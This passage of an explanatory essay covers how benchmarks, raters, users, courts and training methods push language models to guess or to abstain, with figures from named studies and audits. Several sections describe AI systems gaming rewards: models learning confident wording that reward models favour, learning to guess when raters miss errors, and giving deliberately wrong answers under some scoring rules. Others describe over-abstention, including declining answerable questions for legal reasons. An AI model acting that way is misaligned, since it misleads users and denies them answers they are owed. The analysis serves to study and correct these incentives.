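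The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, since nothing about a trivia question makes 3 a more correct penalty than 9, and the choice can change how models rank. In the four-model experiment, with the rubric stated and no check, GPT-5 scored just above Grok 4 without a penalty (0.50 against 0.49) but below it with a penalty of 1 (0.18 against 0.22). Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". They argue that this matters much less once the instructions state the threshold, because the grading is then objective and one model could be the best at all thresholds.

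That last point holds for an ideal model, but existing models seem to fall short. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models effectively did not respond to penalties stated in the prompt. When its researchers trained models with a penalty for errors, separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did better than a single model that had to adapt to different penalties. A company might therefore still have to choose which penalty to favour. A benchmark can test several penalties instead of relying on one, but anyone who combines the results into one score has to decide how much weight to give each, as with proper scoring rules.

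Finally, a scheme that counts every reply as right, wrong or an abstention loses information the asker could use when a model replies "probably one year, but I'm only 60% sure". A model gains nothing by hedging if the grader ignores the hedge, but it loses credit for useful guesses if the grader counts every hedged reply as an abstention. Less specific answers, such as a year in place of a date, raise the same problem.

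Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy, because it at least lets the model abstain. They also doubt that exact probabilities always belong in conversation, citing the example of a chatbot that is 1/365 certain of a birthday. The *Nature* article adds that it would be desirable for benchmarks to handle phrases like "I would guess". This objection seems the hardest to meet within the proposal, because an open rubric gives a developer no reason to train a model to hedge accurately.

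### Which tests penalise errors

Some tests penalise errors, but they mostly measure factual recall. AA-Omniscience does this with its net score, and Kalai and colleagues cite the same kind of score in Anthropic's 2026 system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.6. They note that the score's fixed threshold of 50% won't suit every use but is arguably better than the usual 0%. SimpleQA records abstentions separately from errors, but companies often quote only its accuracy figure, although its designers did not intend this.

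The *Nature* article lists the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks in the survey as giving no credit for abstaining. Humanity's Last Exam is a partial exception because it also reports calibration error, though accuracy remains its primary measure. Kalai and colleagues proposed an open-rubric version of SWE-bench in particular because so many developers follow it. Under SWE-bench's standard scoring, a model that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair.

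## Why raters, users and companies favour confident answers

New benchmark scoring rules would remove one reason for AI systems to guess, but people also judge these systems and may think less of one that admits ignorance. Human experts face the same pressure. Backus and Little's *I Don't Know* (2018; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020) uses game theory to explain why consultants, pundits and other experts so rarely say that they don't know.

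### A model of experts who bluff

In their model, a decision-maker asks an expert a question with two possible answers. The expert is either good or bad, and the question is either answerable or not. A good expert learns the right answer to an answerable question and recognises an unanswerable one, such as a request to estimate demand from data that can't reveal it. A bad expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. After the expert replies, the decision-maker acts on the reply and then judges how likely the expert is to be good. The expert cares mainly about that judgement.

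Suppose a manager employs a good consultant, Clara, and a bad one, Dan, but doesn't know which is which. Three quarters of the manager's questions are unanswerable, and a guess at the more likely answer is right 60% of the time.

Suppose the manager later learns the right answer, but not whether anyone could have known it in advance. If both consultants were honest, Clara would say "I don't know" to three quarters of the questions and Dan would say it to all of them. After hearing this reply, the manager would put the chance that the consultant is good at 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or 43%. Only Clara would give any answers, so a right answer would raise the estimate to 100%.

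That makes bluffing attractive to both of them. A guess has a 60% chance of earning a perfect reputation. If it is wrong, the manager learns only that the consultant didn't know, which is usually true of Clara as well, so the estimate falls back to 43%. On average, a guess earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.77. Even if the manager took every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, a guess would earn 0.60, still more than 0.43.

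Now suppose the manager also finds out whether the question was answerable, perhaps by asking other experts to review it. If Clara says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, the manager's estimate stays at 50%, because Dan would have said the same. If she guesses, the manager learns that she confidently answered a question that a good expert would have recognised as unanswerable, and the estimate can fall to 0.

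Dan can't predict what the review will find. If he says "I don't know", he has a three in four chance of the same excuse and a one in four chance of exposure, for an average of 0.375. A guess helps him only if the question was answerable and he is right, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

| What the manager checks afterwards | Clara, unanswerable question: "I don't know" | Clara: guess | Dan: "I don't know" | Dan: guess |
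|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| The right answer and whether the question was answerable | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.15 |

With the extra check, both consultants do best by admitting when they don't know. If more than about 45% of the questions were answerable, Dan would do better to guess some of the time, though Clara would still say "I don't know" when she should.

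Backus and Little prove more generally that when experts care only about their reputation, checking their answers against the truth never makes them fully honest, but also checking whether the question was answerable can do so. Checking answerability alone isn't quite enough, because Clara also needs some reason to report the right answer when she has it. A small concern for the quality of the decision would be enough. Bluffing also makes her good advice less useful, because a manager who expects bluffs discounts every confident answer.

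With chatbots, the reputation at stake is that of the company selling them. Users and benchmarks mostly check answers against the truth, if they check at all, so the company's situation matches the first row of the table. Test sets that include defective questions, such as UA-Bench, add the other check.

The comparison does not hold for facts that other people know, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. Such a question is answerable and the system is in Dan's position, so a check on answerability reveals its ignorance. A user in effect makes this check when one chatbot says "I don't know" and a rival gives the right date. Checks on answerability should therefore encourage honesty more about questions that nobody can answer than about ordinary gaps in a system's knowledge.

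### Raters and reward models

Developers train chatbots on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare replies and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies the reward model scores highly. If raters like confident wording for its own sake, the chatbot will learn to use it.

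*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used instructions to make models sound more or less assertive and asked raters to mark errors in the replies. Raters were less likely to see errors in the more assertive ones. The study also found that, at the same rated quality, Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command, which its developer had tuned on preference scores by a different method. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differed in other ways too and a good answer may strike people as more assertive.

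*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements, statements with "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain", and statements with "weakeners" such as "I think". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and strengthened ones 0.82, and it scored hedged ones lower still. In the datasets of human choices, raters also slightly preferred plain text to strengthened text, choosing it 9% more often, and they were biased against hedges. So raters mark down expressed doubt, which is enough to teach a model to leave it out, but they don't seem to want emphatic certainty either.

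People hedge when they know less, so a hedged reply may also be a worse one. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) controlled for this by attaching different confidence scores to the same reply, using pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its original pair. A model trained on such rewards is therefore rewarded for claiming high confidence in bad answers as well as good ones.

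These experiments used models that are now obsolete, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested state-of-the-art reward models and still found biases related to overconfidence, flattery and writing style. It warns that training can optimise for familiar phrasing instead of quality.

Raters who had no taste for confidence at all could still teach a model to guess, simply by missing errors. Suppose a rater wants answers only above a confidence threshold t but notices just a fraction d of the wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right will then look right with probability 1 − (1 − p)d. Answering earns a better rating than abstaining when this exceeds t, that is, when

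p > 1 − (1 − t)/d.

If the rater catches every error, d is 1 and the threshold is t, as it should be. If t is 75% and the rater catches 40% of errors, the model does best by answering whenever it is more than 37.5% confident. If the rater catches 25% or fewer, the model does best by answering everything. If assertive wording makes errors harder to notice as well as appealing to raters, it lowers d and gives the model a second reason to guess confidently. Better fact-checking by raters would therefore reduce guessing even if their tastes stayed the same.

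### What users like and what helps them

People may dislike advisers who seem unsure of themselves without disliking uncertainty itself. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice before predicting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

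The advisers were human, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots, but it weakens the usual assumption that the public wants false certainty. "There is a 60% chance that the limit is one year" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's one year" express similar doubt, but people may react to them quite differently.

Hedged wording can lower users' trust in an AI system and still help them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Replies that began with a first-person hedge lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often, but their own answers became more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from people following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker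 effects that were not statistically significant.

A company that judged this feature by user trust, or by how often people accepted its answers, would have removed it. But some people followed wrong answers despite the hedge, so abstaining may still be better where mistakes have serious consequences.

People tend to assume that an answer without a hedge is sound. *Relying on the Unreliable* found in user experiments that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) report in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that users who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised users' confidence without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence,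 users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Weather research suggests that stating uncertainty can improve both trust and decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people play the manager of a road maintenance company deciding whether to pay for salt before a cold night. Participants who saw uncertainty estimates along with the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but combining it with uncertainty estimates gave the best results. This supports the case for AI systems stating probabilities rather than applying a hidden threshold, at least where people repeatedly face the same kind of decision and see how it turns out.

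Fewer experiments have tested outright non-answers. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to turn down a request, including requests beyond its technical abilities. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked replies that steered them towards something the chatbot could do. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether people later found what they needed. It does suggest that people dislike "I don't know" partly because it leaves them with nothing to do next, which a designer can fix without making the system guess.

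### Chatbots that stopped declining news questions

Many companies have moved away from abstention on questions about the news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots with prompts based on false claims in circulation. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that non-responses from ten chatbots fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes largely to live web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had planted. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) adds that developers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts, and that web search and these updates made the chatbots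 more useful and accurate for some questions.

Subtracting the shares of replies that declined or repeated the claim from 100% leaves the share that did neither. The third row comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots.

| Audit | Challenged the false claim | Repeated it | No response | Repeated it, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 26% |
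| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 21% |

Between the two Augusts, the share of good replies from chatbots rose by 14 points and the share of bad replies rose by 17. With an error penalty of L, that is an improvement only if L is below about 0.82, which few people would think high enough for propaganda. The answers also became less reliable, so the chatbots were not just attempting more questions with the same accuracy as before.

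Compared with August 2024, the July audit had 24 points more good replies and only 2 points more bad ones, a change almost anyone would welcome. But according to the same monitor, 40% of replies in June 2025 either repeated a false claim or gave no response, compared with 25% in July. Because results vary this much from month to month, the near doubling of false claims depends heavily on which months one compares. The fall in non-responses is much better established. NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate" counts both non-responses and repeated falsehoods as failures, so a chatbot can't improve that figure by declining to answer.

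NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which presents figures from NPR and NewsGuard, compared chatbots with search engines and found that chatbots failed less often. The 2025 audit made no such comparison. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if it did not challenge the false narrative in any way, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. These definitions differ from NewsGuard's, so the result doesn't show how far the 35% has changed. When a chatbot declines a question about the news, the user will probably turn to a search engine, which can be the riskier source by NPR's measure.

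### Would users abandon a cautious chatbot?

Soon after Kalai and colleagues published their preprint, Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that their remedy would ruin a consumer product. Xing expected that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing also argued that a system has to compare several possible answers to estimate its uncertainty, which makes each reply more expensive. Cheaper hardware would not remove the difference, because it would make guessing cheaper too.

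There is little evidence that users would leave. Xing offered an example from an air-quality project, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements. But engaging less with a display is not the same as leaving a service, and the studies by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on how the doubt is worded. Declining 30% of questions would also be a high rate for everyday use, in which many people ask for help with writing or about well-known facts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declines obscure factual questions much more readily than its predecessor, and OpenAI sells it to the same public. An experiment comparing how long users stay with bold and cautious versions of the same chatbot would settle the matter, but no company has published one.

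Estimating uncertainty by sampling many answers and comparing them does require more computation. Using the probability the system assigned to its own words adds almost none, but it identifies errors less accurately than sampling does.

Whether the better check is worth its price depends on what an error costs. Suppose a reply costs 1 cent and the system samples ten replies instead of one, which adds 9 cents per question. If this prevents one wrong answer in every 20 questions, preventing each error costs $1.80. Someone settling an argument about a film would not pay that, but a lawyer or an engineer would hardly notice it. Xing accepts this, and says that mistakes in fields such as chip design, finance and medical diagnosis are expensive enough to justify the computation.

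If professional buyers get what they need, products made for them should make few errors and decline when in doubt. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this for lawyers in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete or declined |
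|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% | over 60% |

Legal research tools were unreliable even though errors are costly for lawyers and vendors advertised the tools as free of hallucinations or nearly so. The tools differed widely in how often they held back from answering. Ask Practical Law AI was better than Westlaw's tool for lawyers who lose more than about 1.4 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, which must include most lawyers. Lexis+ AI was better than both, however large the loss from a wrong answer, because it was right far more often and wrong no more often. All three products have changed since 2024. The results suggest that the risk of expensive mistakes pushes vendors to make reliable tools only if buyers can check error rates, and at the time the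 vendors had not published any.

### Courts and the cost of false answers

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. At the extra 9 cents per question in the example above, the fine would have paid for checking about 55,000 questions. Courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

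Those penalties fall on the people who use the systems, and they reach AI companies only through customers who demand something safer. A company that puts a chatbot on its website is more exposed. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, lists Air Canada's chatbot among cases where AI errors have already done harm. The chatbot told a grieving customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight, contrary to the airline's policy. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The airline would have owed nothing if the chatbot had declined to answer and referred the customer to the fares page.

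A German ruling goes further, because it holds the maker of the AI liable. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted two related publishers an injunction against Google. In January, someone had searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested. The AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results, began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

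The court found that the overview was Google's own statement, because the system had weighed and combined the pages into new claims that appeared in none of them. It rejected Google's argument that it only displays other people's information. Google also argued that sensible users know they must check the links, but the court held that the chance to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It compared users of the overview to people who read only a newspaper's headline, and added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link. Each further breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

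Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was unusual. That theory may not survive, since the ruling is interim, comes from a court of first instance and faces a planned appeal. Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, says Google plans that appeal and regards the errors as specific and narrow. A Berlin court took the opposite view of AI Overviews at about the same time, treating them as a new format for search results. However, The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* explains that the Berlin case concerned a perfume maker's trademarks, and the overview seems to have summarised other websites fairly accurately.

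The court noted that Google's overview gave no hint that its content could be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. Such a hint might have helped Google, but the court did not say whether it would have been enough. The court also considered that a duty to check might begin only once somebody complains. It did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and the text still was not checked.

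If higher courts agree with the Munich court, companies will face a high error penalty for some questions and almost none for others. A business or living person can sue over a false claim about them, but nobody can sue over a wrong date for a medieval battle or, in most cases, an unhelpful "I don't know". The cheapest response for a company is to decline all questions about named people and firms, including the many it could answer correctly, which would be over-abstention for legal reasons. A better response appeared in the Munich case itself, where Google's overview had changed by the time of the hearing and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

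## Training models to abstain, and filtering their answers afterwards

A company that wants its system to decline doubtful questions and answer the rest can train the model to say "I don't know", using examples or rewards. Or it can let the model answer everything and add a filter that withholds answers with low confidence scores. Training changes the answers as well as which ones are given, while a filter changes only which ones are given, so a fair comparison has to separate the two effects.

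### Learning from labelled examples

Nobody can write one set of "I don't know" examples for every model, because each model knows different facts. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, therefore build the examples from the model's own mistakes:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the reference answers.
2. Sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
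3. For each question, write a training text that contains the question, the reference answer, a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" (if it was right) or "I am unsure" (if it was wrong).
4. Train the model on these texts.

After training, the model answers and then states whether it is sure. A system can treat "unsure" as an abstention. In a variant, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer during training, so the model learns to decline outright.

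The R-Tuning paper compared its method with ordinary training on the same questions, using three small open models. It measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the right ones. R-Tuning did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but it gained more than 3 points in only three of them, all with the largest model (13 billion parameters).

When the model got a question wrong, the training text still contains the right answer, followed by "I am unsure". The model may therefore learn the answer and also learn to add "I am unsure", even though it can now answer correctly. The labels also apply to only one version of the model, so developers have to collect them again after any training that changes which questions it can answer correctly.

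### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use rewards in place of labelled examples. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the familiar scoring rule with an error penalty of 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question.
2. A grader gives each reply its reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
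4. Replies with a positive result become more likely, and replies with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If every reply except a right answer gets a reward of −1, the model has no reason to prefer one over the other. TruthRL gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so the average is −0.5 and the abstention, being above average, becomes more likely. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. In general, training makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold implied by a penalty of 1.

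The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions that the model had to answer without documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
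| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers while reducing right answers by about one percentage point. R-Tuning made the model decline almost as often as TruthRL did, but the remaining answers were no more reliable than before. R-Tuning did better with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, lowering selective risk from 73% to 54%, though TruthRL lowered it to 41%.

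This comparison may underrate R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues used its "I don't know" variant and applied that label to a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt would get at least one of 256 independent attempts right about 92% of the time, and would then be trained to answer a question it almost always gets wrong.

When the model could read retrieved documents, TruthRL also increased the number of right answers. On CRAG, one of the four question sets, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% of questions and wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Part of a model's apparent improvement at abstaining after this training may therefore come from answering more questions correctly.

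### Withholding answers with a filter

A filter needs a confidence score for each answer. Besides the probability that the model gave to its own words, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind R-Tuning, tested three stronger sources:

- The model's own judgement. The score is the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true.
- Agreement between samples. The model answers the question ten more times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes their entropy. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.
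- A probe of the model's internal states. A simple classifier learns from labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right, using the model's internal activity at the end of its reply.

Sampling takes a lot of compute and misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. A probe adds almost no compute in use, but it has to be trained on labelled answers and refitted whenever the model changes.

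A probe can also stop a model before it finishes its answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, at each point in a chain of reasoning, the chance that the final answer would be right. Their system stops the model once that chance falls below a set value. Without early stopping, the small model Phi-3 was right on 16% of olympiad mathematics problems. When the system stopped it early on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. But it solved only about 6 in 100 problems, down from 16. A company would accept that loss mainly if it could pass the abandoned problems to a stronger model or a person.

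### Better answers or better choices

To compare training with filtering, Zhang and colleagues adjusted each filter until it answered the same share of questions as the trained model. At equal coverage, a system can make fewer errors in only two ways: by answering better, or by choosing better which answers to withhold. If r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything and c is the coverage, then

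selective risk = r₀/c − A − W × (1 − c)/c.

W is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered.

For example, suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 40 answers, of which 30 are wrong. That leaves 10 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 16.7%, and W is 75%. A trained model that withholds answers equally well but also corrects a net three answers leaves 7 errors, a risk of 11.7%. Someone who saw only the two risks might conclude that the trained model was better at abstaining, although both have the same W.

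The measurements were close to this imaginary case. Zhang and colleagues paired each of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with each of three sets of factual questions. The original models had got wrong, on average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, and 84.6% of those declined by a filter based on agreement between samples. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, because A was positive in all nine combinations and averaged about 5 percentage points.

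If training helps mainly by improving the answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and leave abstention to a filter. The next table compares this approach, with a probe as the filter, to three kinds of abstention training. Each row gives selective risk at the abstention-trained model's coverage. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining. UCPO is a later reward method designed to keep answer rates from settling in a narrow range.

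| Abstention training | Selective risk of that model | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Training for accuracy and then filtering gave an error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than abstention training. At the answer rates tested, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than simply filtering the untrained model's answers.

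The filtered model's lead over TruthRL is much less decisive, because it comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. On that model, the filtered version's risk was about 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. On this evidence the two approaches are about equally reliable, and the main reason to prefer a filter is that an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

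Accuracy training sometimes made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A developer who kept an old filter on a newly trained model could lose much of the benefit.

### Why changing the reward barely changes the answer rate

An operator might hope to control a trained model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer gets +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise this threshold from 25% to 75% and lower coverage considerably.

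Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with the abstention reward r set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as r increased, although a higher reward for abstaining should lower it. In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost every question at r = −1, where an abstention is penalized as much as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly at r = −0.9, and higher rewards made little further difference.

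Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace part of the problem to dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a group of five replies contains four abstentions, which score 0, and one wrong answer. If an error loses 1 point, the average reward is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the wrong answer's adjusted reward is (−1 + 0.2)/0.4 = −2. If an error loses 9 points, the average is −1.8 and the standard deviation 3.6, which again gives −2. A single right answer among four abstentions always gets +2. Once answers are rare, the size of the penalty therefore has no effect, and training encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 to set the threshold at 90%.

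The same arithmetic would explain the sudden drop at r = −0.9. When a model never gets a question right, its group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a gap of 0.1 between their rewards into the same training signal as a gap of 1.

Che and colleagues also prove that penalties can make a model abstain on almost every question when three conditions hold: answering every question loses points on average, the model's decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal of limited range, and the model can abstain during training.

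Suppose the error penalty is 4.5, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 82%. Half of its questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and the other half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering gains 0.45 points on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so the model should answer only the easy ones. If it cannot yet tell them apart well, it can raise its score fastest by answering fewer questions of both kinds.

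The model should later learn to answer the easy questions again, but by then the training signal has almost vanished. The signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%, or 2,500 times weaker. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This should push the model back towards answering, but its effect contains the same factor, so it fades too. The average reward still rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve appears to show steady improvement.

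Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer them. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering within ten steps, and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again.

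They built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model's first word a choice between answering and refusing. Ordinary training may not meet either condition. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which doesn't change when divided by the standard deviation, and answering everything may not lose points on its training data. Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL models also ended up answering between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the question set. That range fits the lost-penalty explanation better than it fits a gradual drift towards refusing everything.

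### Rewarding an honest probability

To avoid this trap, Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator applies a threshold only when people use the system. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a suitable reward. It combines a point for a right answer with the Brier score as a penalty on the stated confidence:

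reward = c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when s equals p, where it is p². A 60% chance gives an expected reward of 0.36 and an 80% chance gives 0.64, so the model gains from being more accurate as well as from being honest. The point for a right answer is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model that had a 30% chance of being right and said so would expect to lose 0.21. It could avoid that loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

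*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, would give models an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose because its penalties have no limit. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports 60% confidence, its expected logarithmic penalty is about 0.67. Its expected reward is then 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the 0 it could get by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

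Even with the Brier score, the incentive is weak on the hardest questions. Raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving more than one point for a right answer. With two points, the expected reward becomes p + p², and raising p from 0 to 10% adds 0.11.

Damani and colleagues report that their reward substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, both on questions like those in training and on new kinds of questions. Ordinary training for correct answers made calibration worse. Their method also did better than classifiers trained afterwards to assign confidence, which is evidence against relying on a filter alone. But they did not compare it with Zhang and colleagues' accuracy-trained models at equal coverage, so it is unclear which approach would give fewer wrong answers.

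Che and colleagues' own tests support this kind of remedy. Training their 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of two points for a right answer plus the Brier score raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. They measured the model's confidence from its internal states rather than its words, so the result does not show that a chatbot trained this way would give users good probabilities.

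### A learned filter on unfamiliar questions

A filter can also be trained to judge answers. Terven and colleagues built one for Qwen3-14B from a second copy of the model with a small set of extra trained weights. They had the original model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, marked the 8,000 answers right or wrong, and trained the filter to predict the marks from the question and answer alone. On trivia questions, it released more answers than a filter based on the model's own adjusted confidence, and a smaller share of the released answers were wrong.

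To test whether the selector benefited only from extra labelled data, Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 marks to readjust the model's original confidence scores. Coverage and risk hardly changed, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that the original scores did not capture.

They also trained the model to abstain, using four versions of a reward that penalises errors. The best version averaged +0.009 on the trivia questions, compared with +0.042 for the selector and +0.024 for the model's own adjusted confidence. The reward training used only 504 questions and its results varied greatly between runs, so the comparison is not fair. The problem with control also appeared here, as raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

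On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector scored −0.012 on average, while a system that never answers would score 0. At the 85% threshold, it released 4.3% of its answers, and about a third of those were wrong, though the error rate should have been at most 15%. The probabilities, which Terven and colleagues had adjusted on trivia questions, were too high for NQ-Open.

Part of the shortfall came from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 responses across the two datasets found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than never answering.

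### Filters with a statistical guarantee

Some filters come with a guarantee on the error rate, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier did. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, extend the idea to language models and any confidence score. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, say 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, say 5%. The method then has four steps:

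1. Fix a list of possible thresholds before looking at any results.
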